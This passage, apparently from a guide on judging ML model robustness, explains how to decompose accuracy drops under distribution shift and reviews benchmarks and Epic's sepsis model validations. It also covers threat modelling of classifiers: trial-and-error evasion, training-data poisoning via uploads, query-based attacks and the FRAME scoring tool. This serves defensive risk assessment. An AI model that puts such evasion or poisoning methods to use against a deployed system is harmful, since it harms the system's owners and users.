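total drop = Σ (p − q) · a + Σ q · (a − b)

The first sum changes the mix of customers but keeps each group's accuracy the same. The total falls from 88.5% to 83.5%, a loss of 5 points from covariate shift. The second sum keeps the new mix and changes the accuracies. Only trial customers contribute to it, and the result is a loss of 40% × 10 = 4 points from a changed relation between input and answer. Singh and colleagues start from the same split, in the same order.

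In this example, the cause might be a foreign law that requires trial customers to confirm before the company can charge them. At home, many people become paying customers because they forget to cancel a trial. A customer with the same record is more likely to leave under the foreign law.

The split into 5 and 4 points depends partly on the order of the calculation. If the accuracies change first, while trial customers are still 20% of the total, the changed relation lowers accuracy by only 2 points and the new mix lowers it by 7. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) avoid choosing between the two orders by comparing accuracies on a shared mix. This mix gives most weight to inputs common in both datasets, with each group's weight proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the group's shares of the two datasets. For the meal-kit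 company the shared mix is about 40/32/28, so the changed relation accounts for 2.8 points and the mix for 6.2. All three splits add up to 9 points. The 5 and 4 split is the most useful for deciding what to do abroad, because the company would regain 4 points there if it restored the old accuracy for trial customers.

The split also depends on which variables the company recorded. For example, trial customers abroad might mostly come from a discount website, and such customers might be hard to predict in any country. If the company didn't record which site referred each customer, this covariate shift would look like a changed relation.

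The cause is worth finding because the remedy depends on it. If difficult but familiar cases have become more common, Cai and colleagues suggest retraining on the old data with more weight on those cases. If the new data contain unfamiliar cases, the organisation needs to collect examples of them. If the relation has changed, the old data may be of little use, so the organisation needs new labels or an extra column that explains the difference. For the meal-kit company, that column could record whether the customer has to confirm before paying.

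Statisticians have also developed formal tests to tell the causes apart. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), on comparable scales. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) uses two classifiers to distinguish old data from new. One gets only the inputs, and the other also gets the correct answers. If the second classifier does better, the relation between input and answer has probably changed.

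In the paper's tests on synthetic data and altered versions of two real datasets, both the new method and one existing method separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly. Another existing method scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and the best of the rest averaged 0.79. The researchers created these shifts themselves, so the differences were probably cleaner than in ordinary data. They also constructed a case that produces a false alarm. The spread of the inputs changed in a way the first classifier was too simple to detect, but the answers were correlated with the spread. The answers therefore helped the second classifier even though the relation between inputs and answers had not changed.

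### What causes the drop in real data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, asked which kind of shift reduces accuracy more in real tabular data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They mostly trained models on data from one place, such as California, and tested them on data from another, such as Puerto Rico. They found 169 pairs of training and deployment data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and used Cai and colleagues' method to split each drop by kind of shift.

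In most of these pairs, the larger part of the drop came from a changed relation. The paper gives the share of such pairs as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. Liu and colleagues suggest that missing columns are the cause. Two people with the same age, job and education may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because of local wages and prices, which the table doesn't record. They expect the problem to be rarer for images, since a picture usually contains nearly everything needed to identify what it shows.

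Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with large drops in performance, so their finding doesn't establish that most shifts are concept shifts. Most of the shifts they counted were also between places. In the one example over time that they present in detail, which compares health insurance records from 2010 and 2017, concept shift accounted for only 13% of the drop.

Liu and colleagues have since retitled their paper *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* and extended it to cover 60,000 combinations of method and settings. A changed relation is still the most common cause. Algorithms designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones, so a buyer shouldn't treat "trained for robustness" as a reason to skip the measurement. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 moves between places and warns that when the relation changes, the old data may contain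 little information about the new setting.

To find out whom a shift affects most, Singh and colleagues applied a model that predicts public health insurance in Nebraska to data from Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. Both kinds of shift contributed, and demographic variables explained much of the drop. Updating the model only for that subgroup did slightly better overall than retraining it for everybody, though the margins of error overlapped. Retraining for everybody made predictions worse for some people.

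Developers can use general benchmarks to compare methods, but these benchmarks don't show how much shift a particular meal-kit company will meet. WILDS, which Koh and colleagues published in 2021, collects datasets with naturally occurring shifts. In one of them, models identify how people use land or buildings from satellite images that vary by region and year. Cai and colleagues used it to investigate why a popular method for adapting models to new data did no better than ordinary training. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) offers 15 tasks in fields such as finance, education and health care.

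### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy elsewhere?

In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. This pattern became known as "accuracy on the line" because models' scores on the two kinds of data lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. If this pattern holds, a buyer could choose the model with the best test score.

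Liu and colleagues tested the idea with 22 algorithms, each in 200 versions. The table shows their results for seven moves from old data to new. R² measures how well a straight line predicts accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Data and move | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of drop from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
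| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Accuracy on familiar data was a good guide to accuracy on new data in the last two rows, where covariate shift dominated, and a poor one elsewhere. More concept shift didn't always mean a larger drop in predictability, since the taxi data had the most concept shift but only the third-lowest drop. Liu and colleagues chose the first six moves to show a wide range of concept shifts and built the seventh by resampling, so the table can't show how often each pattern occurs.

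In the TableShift benchmark, by contrast, models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data, and the size of the drop was closely related to label shift. The two results may be compatible. A correlation across many tasks can arise simply because some tasks are harder than others on both familiar and shifted data. Such a correlation would not help a buyer choose between models for a single task.

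*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data gathered from several sources. If most positive examples come from one source, a model may learn to recognise the source instead of its target, and will then fail when positive examples are spread differently across the sources. Accuracy in the model's worst-performing group on familiar data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift, but the strength of the shift predicted it well. The study compared only five training runs with different random starting points, and such runs may be too alike to reveal a correlation.

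A strong correlation between models' scores in two settings doesn't rule out a large drop in accuracy. In the move from younger to older people, the R² was 0.84, but accuracy still fell by 11.2 points. A buyer could have picked a good model from its score on younger people, but would have badly overestimated its accuracy on older people. Liu and colleagues found that a small labelled sample from the new setting helps a lot, so collecting one is a better use of money than searching longer for the model with the highest score in the original setting.

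### Large shifts that do no harm

A high PSI doesn't mean that accuracy will fall. If the meal-kit model were 90% accurate for every kind of subscription, the same change in customers would give a PSI of 0.24 but wouldn't change overall accuracy. If the change went in the opposite direction, from 30/30/40 to 50/30/20, the PSI would again be 0.24, because swapping p and q doesn't change the result. With the accuracies from home, the model's overall accuracy would rise from 83.5% to 88.5%.

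In a simulation, Singh and colleagues shifted two columns of data. The model didn't use one of them, and that column had no effect on the correct answer, but three standard tests flagged both. An organisation that receives many alarms about harmless shifts may start to ignore them, so Singh and colleagues have users decide beforehand how large a loss, and how large a subgroup, would matter.

An average can also hide serious harm. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. That small difference could come from a large fall in accuracy for patients with one disease.

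### Failures that leave the inputs unchanged

If a rival company starts selling cheaper meal kits in the home country, more customers will leave. But the customers, their subscriptions and their past orders will look the same as before, so the PSI will be zero and no classifier will be able to tell old inputs from new. Lenders have this problem with the models they use to decide which overdue debts to pursue. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, such a model can appear stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for people to pay. Such economic shocks are a common cause of concept shift. Someone who manipulates a system may also deliberately make the inputs look ordinary.

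The average prediction is no more reliable as a warning sign. If one change in the population makes applicants look riskier and another makes them look safer, the two can cancel out, and an analyst who checked only the average would conclude that nothing had changed.

### Late labels

Only labels can reveal a concept shift, and they often arrive late. Banks usually count a borrower as having defaulted after three missed payments within twelve months, so they can't fully judge new loans until a year has passed. If the relation between applicants' data and default changes in March, the bank won't have complete results for that month's loans until the following March, and by then it will have approved another year's loans with the same model.

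Waiting for outcomes doesn't always settle the matter either. Suppose a bank accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5%, and eight of them default. Even if the model is right, eight or more will default by chance about one time in eight. The bank needs many more customers, or more time, to be sure that anything is wrong.

The labels that arrive first are also unrepresentative. The meal-kit company learns of a cancellation on the day it happens, but it can't record that a customer stayed until three months have passed. One month after a group of customers joins, every known outcome is therefore a cancellation. An analyst who calculated accuracy from these outcomes would measure only how well the model spots people who leave early. A better approach is to wait until everyone who joined in a given month has reached three months, or to compare each month's customers at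 the same point after joining, for example by the share who had cancelled after four weeks.

Some labels are unusable because the organisation acts on the model's predictions. If a company sends a discount to every customer the model expects to leave, some will stay because of the discount, and correct predictions will look like mistakes. The company can avoid this by withholding the discount from a small random share of those customers and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

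## Judging whether someone will try to make the system fail

Comparing old data with new reveals little about attacks. A deployment sample collected before launch probably contains none, because there is no live system to attack yet. An organisation therefore has to estimate adversarial pressure by thinking about who would want the system to fail and what they could do.

Suppose a coffee trader has a model that grades beans from photographs and wants to use it in two places. On a public website, growers would upload photographs of their beans and receive an offer based on the grade. In the trader's plant, a camera above a conveyor belt would send photographs to the same model, and the grade would determine which bag the beans go into.

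### Six questions about attackers

The trader should first ask who gains from an error. Growers do, because they earn more if the model mistakes cheap beans for good ones. A rival buyer could also gain if wrongly low grades drove growers away. For some systems, nobody gains. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that supposedly happened in the real world, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Some of these attacks would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. In other cases, academics attacked a system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. A researcher's demonstration of a weakness is therefore poor evidence that anyone will exploit it.

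People with a motive also need a way to supply inputs or training data. Growers take the photographs, so they control the inputs completely. They may also control some of the training data without the trader realising it. If the trader retrains the model each year on the previous year's uploads, the photographs growers send now will influence next year's grades, including those at the plant.

Fooling a system is easier for people who can see how it responds to their attempts. A grower who submits a photograph to a grading website and sees "grade B, 71% confidence" can tell whether the latest change to the photograph helped. If the website shows only "grade B", the grower learns something only when the grade changes. A grower who sees no result can only guess whether a change helped. Feedback can also be indirect, for example if the website shows a price from which growers can work out the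 grade.

The number of attempts matters because even an unlikely trick will eventually work if someone can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.2%, an attacker has a 2% chance of success with ten attempts and an 86% chance with a thousand. Feedback improves the attacker's odds, because each attempt can build on the last. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, report that recent methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries, even when the attacker knows nothing about how it works.

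The trader should then compare the cost of an attempt with the reward. Suppose each attempt costs a grower a dollar's worth of time. At a success rate of 0.2%, finding a photograph that works takes 500 attempts on average and costs $500. If a higher grade adds $200 to the price of a lot, the grower would lose money by using the trick on only one lot. But if the same trick works on every later lot, the grower is in profit by the third.

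A grower can keep using false photographs for later lots only if nobody notices. The trader will see the real beans when they arrive, so the grower may get one inflated offer and then have their account closed. A trader who resold the sacks unopened would not have this check. Software installed specifically to catch attackers is a safeguard, so the trader should exclude it when judging baseline exposure.

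### A public form and an internal camera

With these questions, the trader can compare the two uses of the model.

| | Public upload form | Camera above the trader's own belt |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from an error | Any grower who wants a higher price | A supplier paid by grade, or a dishonest employee |
| What they can supply | Any image | Real beans, unless they can reach the camera or the network |
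| What feedback they see | A grade within seconds | Perhaps a payment some weeks later |
| How many attempts they get | Hundreds a day | One per delivery |
| What an attempt costs | A minute's work | A lorry-load of beans |
| Who might notice | Whoever opens the sacks | Staff beside the belt |

The same altered image would get the same wrong grade on the website and at the plant. But growers can send the website as many altered images as they like, while hardly anyone can send one to the plant. A laboratory test of the model would not show this difference.

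The camera is not completely safe, since a supplier could put the best beans on top and an intruder on the plant's network could replace the pictures. Calling a system "internal" is also misleading when it runs inside a company but reads material from outside. One example is network intrusion detection software, which searches a company's network traffic for signs of a break-in. Outsiders create much of that traffic but seldom see the software's verdicts, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that such systems are not designed for outsiders to query. This puts the software somewhere between the trader's two uses.

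### NIST's list of what attackers can do

An organisation that answers the six questions from imagination alone will probably overlook some routes of attack. Vassilev and colleagues provide a more systematic list, which classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

For systems that predict or classify, the guide distinguishes three goals an attacker may have. An attack on *availability* blocks or delays other people's use of the system. An attack on *integrity* makes the system give wrong answers that suit the attacker. An attack on *privacy* extracts information about the training data or the model. A privacy attack is not a robustness failure, because the system can keep working correctly throughout. But it can lead to one, since an attacker who has copied a model can practise on the copy without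 being noticed. For systems that generate text or images, the guide adds misuse as a goal and prompt injection as a method.

The guide lists six capabilities. Attackers may control some of the training data, the model, the inputs to the finished system or the source code, or they may be able to send queries and see the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, and describes attackers who can add training examples but can't choose the labels. Growers are in this position if the trader's staff grade the uploaded photographs before retraining.

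Going through the list also turns up possible attackers who aren't growers. If the trader bought a ready-made image model and adapted it, the supplier, or someone who broke into the supplier's computers, could have tampered with the model before the trader received it, without needing access to the website.

Attackers' knowledge ranges from *white-box* (they know everything about the system) to *black-box* (they know little or nothing about it and use the same interface as everybody else). Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. They study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system would do against the worst possible attacker.

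The guide describes which attacks are possible, but it does not help the trader decide which are likely. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

### How FRAME turns answers into scores

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool for ranking the possible attacks on a particular system. The tool is for people who know the system well but are not experts in attacking AI, and it scores each of several dozen attacks from 0 to 10.

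The user chooses an attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire with that person in mind. Of its 33 questions, 11 are about how bad various consequences would be, 18 are about conditions that make attacks easier or harder, and four are about the system itself. A language model rewrites the questions to fit the case. For example, a question about how easily the attacker can manipulate the model's inputs becomes one about how easily they can submit a product review. FRAME converts the answers about consequences and conditions to numbers between 0 and 1.

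It then calculates how feasible each attack is. A table drawn up with experts lists the conditions that matter for each attack, and FRAME multiplies their scores:

feasibility = score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ

The feasibility of a trial-and-error attack depends on how easily the attacker can submit inputs, how much feedback they get, how strictly the owner filters inputs and how much the model relies on hand-designed features. Feasibility is the product of the scores for these four factors. For example, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 would give a feasibility of 0.2, and a zero for any factor would make it zero. Extra rules remove attacks that the multiplication would wrongly leave in, such as a white-box attack by someone who doesn't know how the model works.

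FRAME calculates feasibility separately for digital attacks and physical ones, such as placing an object in front of a camera. It takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results so the least feasible attack on the system gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.

The next factor is the success rate, which FRAME estimates from a database of attacks in published research. It looks for attacks of the same kind on similar systems. If it finds no exact match, it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes a weighted average in which closer matches count for more. For example, if the closest matches, with a weight of 3, succeeded 60% of the time and looser matches, with a weight of 1, succeeded 90% of the time, the estimate would be 67.5%.

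Multiplying the rescaled feasibility by the success rate gives a likelihood for each form of attack. FRAME combines the digital and physical likelihoods as the chance that at least one succeeds. With likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2, that is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. The final score is:

score = 10 × likelihood × impact

Impact is supposed to rise with the number and severity of the consequences, but the formula in the paper's text does the opposite:

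impact = (1 − severity₁) × (1 − severity₂) × …

As printed, FRAME's impact formula gives two consequences with severities of 0.8 and 0.5 an impact of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while a harmless attack gets the maximum of 1. The most likely explanation is a missing "1 −" in front of the product. With it, the two consequences would give 0.9 and the harmless attack 0. Shapira and colleagues use that form to combine digital and physical likelihoods. Their rankings also fit it better, since attacks that owners considered serious ranked highest. Anyone building a version of FRAME from the paper should check this formula first.

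### The shop-review example

One of the systems that Shapira and colleagues assessed ranks product reviews on a shopping website. They chose an attacker who can submit reviews by posing as a buyer.

The top two attacks are both forms of evasion. In one, which scored 5.984, the attacker submits different versions of a review and watches which ones appear near the top of the page. In the other, which scored 5.593, the attacker trains an imitation of the ranking model on public reviews and uses it to write reviews that the real model will probably rank highly. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.849 and 2.737, and copying the model scored 2.682. (One chart in the paper pairs these scores with the wrong attacks, but the prose and a later chart agree with each other.)

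The owners of the system agreed with the ranking. They worried most about manipulated reviews misleading buyers and harming sellers, and less about slowdowns, which users or administrators would soon notice.

Shapira and colleagues then estimated the effect of retraining the model on attacked examples, without attacking a retrained version of the shop's model. FRAME multiplies the old score by the success rate that published research reports for attacks on retrained models. Multiplying by 0.3 lowered both evasion scores, to 1.795 and 1.678, and the slowdown attacks moved to the top of the list.

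This calculation probably overstates the benefit. The old score already includes a success rate, so FRAME should replace that rate with the new one instead of multiplying by both. If retraining lowers the success rate from 80% to 30%, the score should fall to 2.24, three eighths of its old value. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 1.795, which would be correct only if the new success rate were 24%.

The error could change the ranking. Shapira and colleagues do not give the original success rate, but it must have been about 60% or more, because a lower rate could not produce a score of 5.984. If the rate was 60%, the correct score after retraining is about 3.0, and trial and error is still the greatest threat.

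### How far to trust the scores

The success rates come from research that covers some fields much more than others. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in FRAME's database and cybersecurity for 21%. In the years after 2017, when research on attacking vision systems grew quickly, about ten times as many papers dealt with vision as with language. The shop-review model processes text, so it may have few close matches. Published success rates are also probably too high, since researchers have more reason to write up attacks that work.

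GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the details of each attack from the papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 random records and found an average accuracy score of 0.8. They regard this as confirmation that the extraction works, but it leaves plenty of room for error. With so few records, the true average could be as much as 11 percentage points higher or lower. It is also unclear which details were wrong, which matters because an error in a success rate would directly affect the scores, while one in an author's name would be harmless.

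Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including an email filter, a mobile-network controller and a satellite system. Three experts gave it an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. However, they read FRAME's output before judging it and reached their verdict together, so their ratings were not independent of FRAME or of each other. It is easy to agree with a list of plausible attacks in a plausible order, so a more informative test would have had each expert rank the attacks without seeing FRAME's list, and then compared the results.

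The owners' agreement is even weaker evidence. The people who judged FRAME's rankings of attacks had also filled in the questionnaire. If they answer that wrong rankings from their system would be very serious and slowdowns would not, FRAME will tend to put attacks that cause wrong rankings at the top, and they will naturally agree. Nobody attacked the six systems to check whether the highest-scoring attacks were the ones that worked. The owners' answers are also confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

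Even if every input were correct, the scores would not show which of two systems is more exposed, because the rescaling step gives the most feasible attack on any system a 1, however hard that attack is. Suppose three attacks have feasibilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 on a public system, and 0.005, 0.001 and 0.0001 on an internal one. Each attack is a hundred times less feasible on the internal system, but after rescaling both systems get 1, 0.59 and 0. The coffee trader could therefore use FRAME to rank the attacks on the upload form, but not to compare the form with the camera. The top attacks on the email filter and on a system that ranks product photographs both scored 7.48, but the two systems may not be equally exposed.

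The final score also combines feasibility, which is close to exposure, with the success rate, which reflects sensitivity, and impact, which is a form of severity. A buyer may want to keep these apart. Feasibility accounts for some safeguards, such as input filtering. To judge baseline exposure, a user could answer the filtering questions as if there were no filters and look at the feasibility products before FRAME rescales them.

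Two of the six questions fall largely outside the tool. FRAME does not cover who would gain from a failure, because the user chooses the attacker beforehand. If the user picks an outside criminal and forgets about resentful employees, the analysis will cover the wrong attacker. FRAME also has no question about how many attempts the attacker can make. The three experts suggested adding one, because monitoring might expose an attacker who needs many queries.

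FRAME is most useful as a checklist. Its questions about access and feedback are concrete enough for an engineer to answer, and answering them can reveal attack routes the owner had missed. For example, the top attack on the mobile-network controller went through the training data, because the controller learns from traffic that users' devices send.

### What real attackers do

Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers posted more than 11,000 papers on attacking and defending AI systems between 2021 and July 2024. Many of the attacks, like the one on the kidney-cancer network in the first section, compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the model's error. These attacks are very effective, but the attacker normally needs the model itself or a good imitation of it.

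*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who attack AI systems for gain mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against the attacks studied in academic research. The team came from universities and companies, including Meta and Norton, and drew some of its evidence from a commercial product.

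That product detects phishing pages, which imitate the websites of banks and other firms to steal passwords. It combines several models that examine how a page looks and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers went through 4,600 uncertain cases and found 100 in which someone had tried to evade the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had used optimisation.

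The sample contained only uncertain cases, so it excluded pages that the detector had confidently passed as harmless, which are the kind an attacker with better methods would produce. People also examined the 100 cases by eye, and they could have mistaken a carefully computed change for ordinary image noise. The case shows that simple evasion is common enough to find, but we can't conclude from it that sophisticated evasion is rare.

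Later work generally supports the main claim, though much of it cites the same paper. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) repeats that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites their work for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. It adds that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. Evidence from identity checks also supports the claim, since people have tried to fool face recognition with masks, wigs and pictures of somebody else.

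Attackers can still succeed with simple methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not use gradients, but suggests that they could follow much the same strategy by making random changes and keeping the best ones. An attacker without gradients needs more attempts, but this is only a small obstacle if the system allows unlimited free attempts.

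Laboratory tests can therefore make real attacks look either easier or harder than they are. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that researchers usually attack a model on its own, while real attackers have to get past the whole system around it, generally without inside knowledge. This makes real attacks harder. But researchers also tend to limit themselves to changes that people can't see, a limit real attackers don't face. If no one at the coffee trader's office looks at the uploads, a grower can send a picture that any person would recognise as fake.

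The evidence may also go out of date quickly, because attackers choose methods partly by how much money and effort they take. Few criminals could write optimisation code in 2022, but a language model can now write it for them. An organisation should therefore not assume that a method nobody uses now will stay unused.

For now, the findings are a reason to assume more potential attackers. The trader can't protect the model just by keeping its internal details secret, because cropping or blurring a photo can fool a model without those details or advanced mathematics. Anyone who gains from an error and can reach the upload form is therefore a potential attacker. Before launch, the trader can test the system by asking a few employees to spend an afternoon trying to get bad beans graded as good. If they succeed simply by photographing someone else's beans, the system has a serious problem.

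## Hospitals and medical devices

Few people have a motive to fool a hospital's diagnostic software, so most of its exposure comes from ordinary differences between hospitals. Two hospitals may use different scanners, or the same scanner with different settings. A university hospital treats complicated cases that smaller hospitals refer to it. Staff on one ward may record a patient's temperature every hour and staff on another twice a day.

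Hospitals also struggle to find out when a model was wrong. Successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, and doctors may not discover a missed tumour until the patient has symptoms.

The meaning of an input can change even between departments of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables examined were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only blood lactate was consistently associated with sepsis in all nine departments. Some of the gap may come from differences in patient numbers, because associations are harder to confirm in small groups. Machine learning models were more robust across departments than fixed-rule scores.

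### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health organisations. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not been involved in developing it. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes during these stays. They identified sepsis using a combination of official surveillance criteria, diagnostic codes and clinical signs, and found it in 2,552 stays (7%).

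Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total.

The model helped less than its 843 correct alerts suggest, because in 660 of these cases the patient received timely antibiotics anyway. Doctors had not treated the other 183 patients in time, so there was about one such patient for every 38 alerts, including false ones.

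Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the alert threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, that hospitals need to tune the model before use, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

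### Scores from after treatment had begun

Part of the gap in the 2021 result came from how each side defined sepsis, though the result is often taken as a clear case of a model failing at a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the work, says that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. He says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

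Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing of a model's scores affects its measured performance. They calculated performance three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests among the signs of treatment.

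| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before those criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model, the hospital and the patients are the same in all three rows. When every score counted, the model did better at Michigan than Epic had claimed, so moving to a new hospital may not explain much of the gap between Epic's figures and 0.63. However, nobody has repeated Epic's exact calculation at Michigan.

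The model did badly in the last row partly because it used clinicians' actions as evidence. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, and the model then appears to have predicted sepsis. Kamran and colleagues call this *label leakage*. Some of the drop may instead be because less information about a patient is available early in a stay.

Leakage is mainly a flaw in the model's design, but it also increases exposure. If a hospital tells its doctors to order blood cultures for every feverish patient, a culture order is no longer a strong sign of sepsis. This is concept shift, and it can happen suddenly without any change in the patients.

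These differences in method make published results hard to compare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in external tests. That range may reflect differences in method as well as variation between hospitals, since Kamran and colleagues got the same 0.47 at Michigan by excluding scores from after treatment began.

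### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model first. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

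| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This comparison is more informative than comparing the new figures with the 0.63 from 2021, because the later study included emergency visits that ended without a hospital stay. Many of those patients were plainly not septic, so any reasonable model would rank them low, which would raise its AUROC.

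An alert threshold copied from another hospital may catch fewer cases than it did there. A threshold of 35 caught 60% of cases at MetroHealth. Michigan had to lower the threshold to 14 to catch the same share, and would have caught fewer at 35.

Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital. The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose patients were more complicated and stayed longer. Laboratory habits also mattered, because the model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The team therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so the AUROCs don't cover some of the patients who most needed quick treatment.

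False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

The study may also overstate the new version's accuracy. It counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. The new version sent alerts to those clinicians, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. The old version ran silently and could not influence orders in this way. However, the sepsis rate did not change significantly when the new version came in, which is some evidence against this bias. The definition also excludes anyone whose sepsis went untreated, so the results omit cases that everyone missed.

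### A version that held up across nine hospitals

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at nine hospitals of one Massachusetts health system, hiding the scores from clinicians to avoid the influence of alerts. The study covered 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024.

The AUROC was 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two small critical access hospitals. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the overall AUROC of 0.89. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75, far above the old version's 0.47. At one threshold the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find each case. The old version needed about eight checks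 per case at Michigan in 2021, but caught only 33% of cases.

The main difference is that the health system had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from the previous year. All nine hospitals also used the same record software. The test therefore shows that a locally trained model can work across varied hospitals in the same system, but it doesn't show that the model would work in a system that hadn't trained it. Dutta and colleagues found no decline over time, though their test lasted less than six months and didn't include a winter, when flu and other infections change who comes to hospital.

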